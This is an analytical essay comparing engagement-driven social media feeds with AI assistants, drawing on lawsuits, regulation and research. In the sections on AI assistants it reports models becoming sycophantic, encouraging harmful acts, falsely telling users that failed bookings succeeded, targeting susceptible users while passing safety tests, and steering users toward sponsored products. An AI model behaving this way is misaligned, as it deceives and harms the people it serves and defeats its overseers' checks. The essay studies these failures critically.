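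A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama. It will pay the state $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Some of the wording matches Meta's agreement, but Keller considers the promised product changes "pretty weak" by comparison. The conditional payment gives Alabama a financial reason to encourage other states to settle with TikTok, possibly on similarly weak terms. States that want Meta's remaining $5 billion have a reason to insist on stricter terms, because Meta will pay it only if its rivals' obligations are equivalent to its own.

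Keller argues that settlements like these let officials obtain what the First Amendment would stop them from imposing by law, without giving users, including children, a chance to object. That would help explain why the settlement changes more of the product than the New Mexico judgment does. But the changes depend on what a company will agree to, and Meta did not agree to change the default ranking.

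### Europe and Australia

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the feed itself, and its rules cover adults. Since 2023 the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. Meta offered one, but its apps went back to the personalized feed when people reopened them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025, more than two years after the requirement took effect, a Dutch court ruled that resetting the feed undermined users' freedom to choose. It ordered Meta to let people in the Netherlands keep the feed they had selected.

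The European Commission has also used the act against addictive design. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened a case. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the law because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to change its recommender system, which no American court has required of a platform. But the preliminary view is still an accusation that TikTok can answer, and the rewards scheme was much easier to give up than the feed, on which TikTok's whole business depends.

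Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, but the survey figures given earlier suggest that most of the children who had accounts before the ban still had one three months later. Children can also watch some platforms' videos without logging in. The ban doesn't require any change to the ranking, so a 16-year-old who opens an account gets the same engagement-based feed as before.

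### Late correction or partial correction?

One reading of this record is that society noticed a harmful product and corrected it, as it did with cigarettes and unsafe cars. Meta expected to set aside about $10 billion in a single quarter for its settlement with the states, a cost that any company designing an app for teenagers now has to consider. It also accepted changes it had been free to make for years, such as hiding likes by default. On this view, the process was slow because evidence takes time to collect. The market argument would then need only a small amendment: popular products serve their users reasonably well once courts can make companies pay for serious harm.

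The other reading is based more on timing and scope. The changes in the states' settlement are due almost seven years after Meta's May 2020 presentation on teenagers' unhappiness with their use. Someone who was 13 at the time will be an adult by then and won't be covered by the settlement, which gives American adults almost nothing. Even for minors, it mostly limits how long they can use the feed and leaves the default ranking unchanged.

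The first reading fits the protections for minors fairly well, but the second describes ranking more accurately. Outside pressure has changed when teenagers can use a feed much more than it has changed what the feed is optimized for, and the companies fought many attempts to go further.

However, the lack of a correction for adults is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it may seem. Courts and regulators respond to serious harm, and the measured harm to adults is small. Users would have little basis to sue over a feed that is only somewhat worse than the one they would choose. If a proxy does most of its damage through small losses to many people, lawsuits will probably never correct it, and only competition or the companies' own judgement could.

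The settlement may also produce better evidence. It sets up an independent research foundation and requires Meta to give it data from users who consent. The prompts every 15 minutes resemble the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed as a test of moreishness. If Meta's data include what teenagers do after each prompt, researchers could estimate how moreish Instagram is for the people most likely to have trouble leaving it.

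## Evidence on AI assistants used by millions

The record on AI assistants is much shorter than the one on feeds, since OpenAI only released ChatGPT in November 2022. It consists mainly of one well-documented failure, some laboratory experiments and simulations, and surveys of people who use chatbots for companionship. Much of it concerns sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. A sycophantic assistant pursues a goal close to the right one, because answers that people like often, but not always, help them.

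### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One user complained on the company's forum that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the update.

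OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response is scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, much as they choose the weights in a feed's ranking formula. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

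A example with made-up numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If thumbs-ups don't count, the honest answer wins. If the chance of a thumbs-up is added with a weight of 0.5, the two answers tie at 1.05. At any higher weight the flattering answer wins, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

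OpenAI's explanation is similar but less certain. The company believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have worsened the problem in some cases. OpenAI has not published the weights or said how much the new signal contributed.

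The tests before the launch are the closest parallel with feeds. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to follow the metrics over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

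Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April, three days after the rollout finished, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Facebook, by contrast, took about three years after the first internal warnings to stop using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is good evidence against the idea that a successful AI company will inevitably keep a bad proxy. But the comparison with Facebook makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI had an earlier version of the model ready to restore, and anyone who read a reply could see the fault and post a screenshot of it. Someone scrolling through Facebook can't see that a stranger's comment now counts for more than a friend's like. OpenAI also withdrew only one update,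 whereas Facebook had to give up part of a formula on which it had based the product. In its post, OpenAI calls user feedback "critical" to its decisions and doesn't promise to stop training on it.

The April update was bad enough for people to mock. A milder version of the same fault, such as making the model agree with its users 5% more often, might have passed the same A/B test and lasted much longer. In Shirali's model of people trying to steer an algorithm, users are least likely to correct recommendations that are only slightly worse than what they want.

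OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch approval process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. If it keeps this commitment, its staff will be able to overrule the metrics, which Facebook's staff apparently couldn't do with MSI.

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said the company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The first goal is better than those Facebook and YouTube started with. The second is close to Zuckerberg's assumption that people use something more because it is valuable to them. Whether that assumption holds for assistants depends on why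 people come back.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, so many users missed GPT-4o that the company quickly brought it back, as Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. The model they missed did not include the April update, and they may have wanted it back for many reasons, including its warmth, habit or work they had built around it. OpenAI gave its customers what they wanted, as a company in a competitive market should. The episode also suggests that a company trying to make its assistant less agreeable could face resistance from the people it is trying to help.

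### Why people return to a flattering assistant

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common sycophancy is and whether people like it. They gave 11 leading models requests for advice and descriptions of conflicts, and compared the answers with human ones. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models sided with these writers 51% of the time on average, so sycophancy wasn't confined to one update or one company.

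The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. Half the participants got a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and the others got one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments with imagined conflicts produced larger effects in the same direction.

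These people also rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, and were 13% more willing to use the model again, according to Fortune (2026). Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because, although it is harmful, it also drives engagement.

The study measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, so it can't show whether they later apologized less or returned to the AI more often. No one judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some of those who became more confident may have been justified. The experiments with imagined conflicts are better on this point because forum users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

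In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if people had no preference. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective.

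A small majority of people preferred an AI that flattered them. Around 45% preferred one that didn't, enough to support a competing product if they could find one and would stay with it. Many of those who chose flattery may also have wanted company more than advice, which is reasonable in a short chat.

Both studies suggest that the problem is harder to detect in AI assistants than in feeds. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's users said they didn't want the political posts its ranking chose for them, so asking people exposed the gap between engagement and stated preference. But people who have just been flattered by an assistant tend to say that the answer was good, that they trust the model and that they would use it again. A company could therefore replace clicks with ratings, as YouTube partly did, and still reward flattery. Later measures should work better, such as asking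 people after a month whether they are glad they took the advice.

Return visits, which OpenAI tracks, have the same weakness. If flattery makes people more willing to come back, a rise in the number who return each week could mean the assistant has become either more useful or more agreeable.

### Training a model on approval

Two teams have used simulations to study the effects of stronger pressure to please. Unlike the mathematical models of feeds, these experiments trained real language models, but software played the users.

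Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained it on the results. The conversations covered four situations:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
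|---|---|---|
| Someone tells a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage them |
| Someone asks for a flight or other booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Say that the booking went through, or talk them out of the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Nudging them into it, since they then enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
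| Someone asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, which is less surprising given that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. They acknowledge that the smoking scenario in particular is unrealistic, and that most people in therapy might prefer a hard truth to encouragement.

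Their next experiment answers much of this objection. They made only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users susceptible, meaning that these users approved of harmful encouragement while everyone else disapproved. The model learned to use details in the users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart. It gave the susceptible users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had been susceptible in this way, that would have been 10 million people.

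An ordinary test would probably miss this. If approval among the susceptible 2% rose from 50% to 90% while everyone else's stayed the same, average approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and the company would see a slightly better product. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently than before training.

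A feed can also show different people different posts, but it can only choose from what somebody has already written, while an assistant can write whatever a particular person would approve of.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the model's scores on the safety tests but had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training worked better but sometimes led to subtler problems. In the booking scenario, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it more often steered people away from booking at all.

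No real people took part in the experiments, and the models were small and dated from 2024. Developers also train assistants on much more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI's account shows. The experiments therefore describe what happens when approval dominates training and some people approve of things that hurt them. The April update was a milder case of this and produced the weakest form of the behaviour.

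In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that write for an audience instead of talking to a user. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the version the majority preferred. In one method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the texts for problems.

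The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem, before and after training by the method that used comments:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product (sales) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
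| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% shown in the bottom row. The other model's disinformation fell in the same test.

The gains in popularity were small too. The abstract describes a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but no purchases took place. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original model. The 14% comes from a different training method, and the method that produced the 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation also increased when training had barely made its pitches more popular, so some of the problems may be side effects of the training rather than the reason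 audiences liked the result.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). A model can therefore learn from simulated people what persuades real ones. The study is better evidence of what companies, candidates and influencers might do with AI than of whether an assistant serves the person using it. Its nearest precedent is the publishers and politicians who changed what they wrote when Facebook changed its ranking.

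### Companion apps

On companion apps, people talk to a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or fictional character. Many users want the conversation itself, so time spent talking is much closer to being the product than when somebody asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet.

Some developers have optimized for engagement directly. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, about the companion app Chai. The app generated several possible replies to each message, and a model trained on users' behavior in earlier conversations scored them. The app then sent a reply that scored well. This is engagement-based ranking applied to chatbot replies instead of posts. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

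The higher retention suggests that people valued the more engaging chatbot, by the standard platforms use to defend their feeds. But the tests didn't measure whether those people were better off, and a lonely person could easily keep using a chatbot without benefiting from it.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, is the largest study of AI companion users to combine a survey with real conversations. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats containing over 460,000 messages. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner.

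People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being. But among people who used them equally intensely, those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. This was true whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated reasons, their descriptions of the relationship or their chats. When the researchers relied on stated reasons, the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensely or shared more about themselves with them.

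A survey taken at one time can't show whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. Zhang and colleagues offer both explanations. Stanford HAI's announcement of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is less careful. It quotes senior author Diyi Yang as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which the data can't establish.

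The announcement also reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with few friends and relatives to rely on, but the paper's figures suggest otherwise. The positive link between intense use and well-being was, if anything, stronger among people with smaller networks, and the negative link between using chatbots for companionship and well-being didn't depend on network size. The paper does support the more modest conclusion that people with small networks are more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, with no sign that this makes up for the lower well-being that goes with having few people around them.

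Studies that follow people over time can give somewhat better evidence. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. It found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may then make them lonelier. This would be close to the worst case for an engagement metric, because the app would deepen the loneliness that brings people back. But something else in people's lives could cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness, a problem shared by the studies that follow teenagers on social media.

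Researchers at Aalto University interviewed 18 users of AI companions. They found that people often started using them during loneliness, grief or a break-up, and that their reliance deepened in stages, as it does in close human relationships. Some used the chatbot to practise difficult conversations before having them with a real person. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers don't claim to know whether relying on AI for emotional support does more good than harm.

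Companion apps optimize for a proxy similar to the one feeds use, and the evidence of harm resembles the early evidence on feeds, with many correlations and few experiments. A deactivation experiment like the ones on Facebook would help show whether the apps cause the harm, and so would an A/B test of engagement training that also measured how lonely people felt after three months.

### The Scout memo

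In June 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal plan for Scout, an "always-on" agent that Microsoft had just announced for its office software. The plan would take Scout through three phases "from addictive app to agentic platform". The first was to "make people addicted" by adding users and building tools that would make them depend on Scout daily, which the plan described as "already happening organically". The plan resembles documents from the lawsuits against Meta.

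Two days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote to staff that this was "absolutely a non goal". The message went to about 50 of the company's top engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan*. Nadella claimed not to know who was "writing and leaking this nonsense" and suggested they might want to work elsewhere. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* pointed out that the document named its authors, including Omar Shahine, the vice president in charge of Scout. The document also stated that its authors had written it with an AI and that a human had verified every sentence.

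A Microsoft spokesman said the goal was "more time back", not more screen time. In *Should AI Be Addictive?*, Battelle (2026) found the story notable because Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and so has less reason than most to want people's attention.

The memo shows that the people building an assistant could treat daily dependence as a goal in itself, even at a company that sells mainly software. It doesn't show that Microsoft trained Scout to hold people's attention, or that anyone used it more than they wanted to. People in the software industry often call a product addictive when they mean that customers like it, and somebody might depend on Scout every day because it handles their email well.

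Meta's internal goals for time spent remained in place for years and became public mainly through lawsuits. Nadella disowned Scout's within days, about ten weeks after the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Companies now know how the wording of such goals will sound in court, which could make them more careful about how they design assistants, or only about how they word memos.

### Whether assistants moderate opinion

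The most encouraging evidence concerns politics and facts, where people have often blamed feeds for doing harm. The Financial Times argued in a March 2026 analysis that AI assistants tend to moderate people's views where social media did not. This is plausible because a feed shows people posts by those who most want attention, while an assistant answers a question and developers have trained it to be accurate and fairly neutral.

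In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 for three rounds. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. None of the polarization experiments that changed people's feeds reported an effect that lasted so long after the change ended.

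But that model had instructions to talk people out of their theories, and an assistant in ordinary use doesn't. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to normal use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In a British survey, 13% of eligible voters had used an AI chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did. That is a better result than most experiments have found for feeds, although feeds inform people too: people who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment knew less about the news.

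To show that assistants moderate opinion across a population, researchers would need to give some people an assistant for months, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' views. Showing that a model gives moderate answers to a researcher's neutral questions isn't enough, because people often reveal their views in how they ask, and a sycophantic model will shift its answers towards those views. An assistant that agreed with everybody could score well on a test of political balance while leaving each person more certain of what they already believed.

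An assistant's ability to change minds can also serve other ends. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on approval agreed with even the most extreme political opinions. If assistants do moderate people's views now, this is probably because of how developers chose to train them. A company that gave more weight to approval or return visits could lose the effect without noticing.

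## Where feeds and AI assistants are alike and where they differ

How much weight a company gives to approval or return visits will depend partly on who pays for the assistant, what customers can notice and how easily they can leave. All three helped keep engagement in place as the proxy for feeds, and assistants differ from feeds on each. The last column of the table shows how each difference is likely to affect whether a bad proxy lasts.

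| Feature | Feeds | AI assistants | Compared with feeds, a bad proxy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Advertisers | Mostly firms and subscribers, with a small but growing part from advertisers | Less likely to last, for now |
| What training rewards | Predicted clicks, replies and watch time | Human ratings, written principles and tasks with checkable answers | Less likely to last where answers are checkable |
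| How users express what they want | Mostly through behaviour | In words | Less likely to last |
| Whether users can judge the result | They can judge a post, but can't see what the ranking left out | They can test code, but often can't test advice | More or less likely, depending on the task |
| What holds users | Their friends | Habit, stored history and connected tools | Less likely to last, if users can see the fault |
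| Who makes the content | Other people, for an audience | The assistant, for one person | More likely to last |
| Whether it acts for the user | No | Increasingly | More likely to last |

Some rows matter more than others because they can affect other rows. For example, a company that comes to depend on advertising also has a reason to change what its training rewards.

### Who pays

Advertising pays for feeds, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money in other ways. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, gets roughly 80% of its revenue from businesses, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. OpenAI sells subscriptions, business products and developer access to its models. In February 2026 it also began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go subscription.

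ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. Its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the figure at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. At those two later rates, advertising would supply 6 to 9% of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projects for 2026. The actual share will be lower, because the business started from nothing in February.

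Ad revenue per person is still very small. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so $2 billion a year comes to about $1.67 per user. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year, as much as the ads for nearly 60 average users. For now, OpenAI gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by keeping that user chatting for another ten minutes.

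That may not last. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) compared the modest first version, a sponsored link below the answer, to how Google and Facebook started, and predicted that the eventual business would "make Instagram look tame".

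Before launching ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would put users' trust ahead of revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the software that picks the ads runs separately from the system that writes the replies, although a language model reads the chat to nominate ads.

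This separation should prevent an advertiser from buying a favourable answer. It does less to solve the problem with feeds, because advertising revenue rises with the number of conversations whichever system chooses the ads. Anthropic makes this argument in *Claude is a space to think*, where it promises to keep Claude free of ads. It argues that even ads outside the answers would reward the company for how much time people spend and how often they return, while the most useful conversation may be short. OpenAI has ruled out optimizing for time spent, but it does consider return visits.

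Anthropic gives up little by taking this position. It sells mainly to firms, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research company Emarketer that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Anthropic has also not ruled out changing its position, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that it will do so once it has enough users.

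PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports that Altman replied that OpenAI would never run ads of the kind Anthropic had mocked in a commercial, and that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people". He has a point about access, because without ads, people who can't pay might have a worse assistant or none. But they are also the people most exposed to whatever advertising does to the product. Free users can turn ads off only by accepting fewer messages a day. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit with 91 simulated accounts, which found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

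Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its ads in ChatGPT, expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but doubted that later ones would, according to Futurism. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which weakened its early promises about users' control of their data. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was allowing some ads for health and financial products and had changed its ad rules four times since March. OpenAI had originally promised to keep ads away from conversations about sensitive topics such as health during the test. Accepting ads for health products does not in itself break that promise, so the change is only weak evidence for Hitzig's prediction.

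### Other ways of paying

Charging by use can tempt companies to let their assistants waste effort. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). If an assistant takes twice as many steps as it needs to finish a job, the customer pays roughly twice as much. Like time spent on a feed, usage is therefore a flawed proxy for value, because it rises both when the assistant does more good work and when it wastes effort.

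Customers of AI assistants get a bill for their use, while Instagram's users get no bill for the hours they meant to spend on something else. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and it describes companies turning to cheaper models.

A flat subscription has nearly the opposite effect. The company earns the same however much a subscriber uses the assistant, and every answer costs it money to produce. It profits most from subscribers who find the assistant useful enough to renew but don't use it very much. If Instagram earned its money this way, it would have little reason to keep people scrolling.

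None of these arrangements helps a person who uses an assistant that somebody else has paid for. A travel company, for example, might pay to use a model on its website and have reason to favour the flights that earn it the highest commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts a test by Wu and colleagues of 23 leading models in such a situation. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator gently nudged them to. This can happen even if the model's developer sells no advertising. When firms pay for an assistant, it is tied to their interests, and their customers may be in much the same position as people who scroll through a feed.

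### What training rewards

Developers of assistants can train models on more than logged behaviour. They collect ratings from people, who reward flattery as well as quality. They also write down principles and train models to follow them, as Anthropic does with a document it calls Claude's constitution. And they use tasks with answers that software can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, where flattering the user doesn't affect the result.

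Each of these measures is still a proxy. Tests may not cover the fault that matters, and a person or another model has to judge whether an answer follows a principle. But using several measures helps if they go wrong in different ways. A flattering answer that gets a high rating may fail a fact check. On a feed, a provocative post tends to do well on replies, clicks and viewing time together. The protection is weakest for personal advice, where there is often nothing to check and ratings have more influence.

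The mixture can also get worse without anyone intending it, as it did in the GPT-4o update. Gonca Gürsun, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems learn behaviour, argues that systems usually go wrong this way. In *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI*, Gürsun lists satisfaction, perceived helpfulness and subscription retention among the things companies reward, and notes that none is bad in itself. A model rewarded for sounding convincing will drift towards sounding convincing even if nobody at the company wants it to.

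Such drift may be harder to trace in an assistant. Engineers at X can look up the weight given to a reply and change it, and the company's former head of product could blame ragebait on one predictor. Nobody can look up a language model's learned goal in the same way. One reason Anthropic gives for avoiding ads is that its understanding of how models turn the goals it sets into behaviour "is still developing".

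### Asking for what you want, and judging what you get

Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) argues that feeds relied on looks and clicks because those were the only signs of intent they could read, while a language model can process what people say they want. It compares feeds to a waiter who sees a customer glance at the cakes and brings cake, even though the customer ordered an egg-white omelette. After a few rounds of this, the menu offers only cake.

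Assistants have an advantage over feeds because users can tell them what they want. Shirali's listener had to keep turning down enjoyable songs to get calm ones, but someone using an assistant can write "shorter, and don't praise me". *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a request of about thirty tokens, or around twenty words, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

But asking for a comparison helps only people who think to ask, and someone who doesn't suspect that a flight is sponsored has no reason to. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with ads embedded in a chatbot's answers, in which many more participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them than clicked on the link that disclosed them. People expect such requests to work, but the company decides which ones the assistant will obey and could have it ignore them.

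Users can tell an assistant what they want, but what they want now may still conflict with what they would want on reflection. Someone who asks whether they were right to send an angry email may sincerely want to hear yes. An assistant that understands this and says yes serves the same impulse that a feed would have to infer from clicks.

People's ability to judge an answer depends more on the task than on the product. A programmer can check code by running it. Anthropic gives a harder example, in which a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant could explore stress, habits and surroundings, or it could steer the conversation towards something to buy, and the user might not be able to tell whether a recommendation had a commercial motive. Participants in *Ads that Talk Back* often noticed the ads because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they were used to. The researchers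 warn that ads would be harder to detect if mainstream chatbots carried them, because people would lose that basis for comparison.

### Why people stay

An assistant works just as well if none of the user's friends have it. Its users therefore avoid the collective trap in which some students would pay to have TikTok gone for everyone but would have to be paid to quit alone. Employees may feel a weaker pressure of the same kind to use AI because their colleagues do, but that doesn't stop them from choosing a better assistant.

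Firms do seem to switch AI providers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited by Axios. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that customers' dislike of several new Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI help explain why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, although revenue still grew 45% in those three months. Large buyers also have influence that no Facebook user has. Anthropic's five biggest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*), so a complaint from any of them would matter.

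Consumers probably switch assistants less. Forrester expected ChatGPT's heaviest users to put up with the ads because they had built their habits around it, and only 6% of users to switch to a paid tier. An assistant that remembers two years of someone's conversations and has access to their calendar and files becomes hard to replace, even if none of their friends use it. In terms of the earlier example of feeds X and Y, switching could get harder each year until a better assistant was no longer worth the trouble.

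Easy switching also has a drawback, because it makes companies respond to whatever customers notice and like. This helps when the fault is broken code. But if the fault is flattery, and a small majority of users prefer the flattering version, a company that makes its assistant more honest could lose users faster than Facebook would have by demoting angry posts, because Facebook's users had their friends to keep them there. Competition among assistants may therefore correct some proxies very well and others badly.

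### Is the comparison too harsh, or too kind?

The argument that the comparison is unfair to assistants relies on most of these differences. A feed is narrow software that ranks other people's posts by engagement, because its owner sells attention. Many people get an assistant to finish something. They know what they asked for and can often see whether they got it, and they or their employer will stop paying if they didn't. Anthropic comes closest to this view, at least for assistants without ads, and Every makes the argument about language.

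Gürsun and Hitzig think AI assistants may be more harmful than the comparison with feeds suggests. Gürsun argues that a feed shows people many competing voices, while an assistant combines them into one. Two people who ask about the same news could get accounts that differ in emphasis and in whom they blame, even if nobody meant to mislead them. Gürsun calls these "explanation bubbles". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, users have given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor", partly because they believed it had no agenda. Hitzig fears that advertising built on this archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

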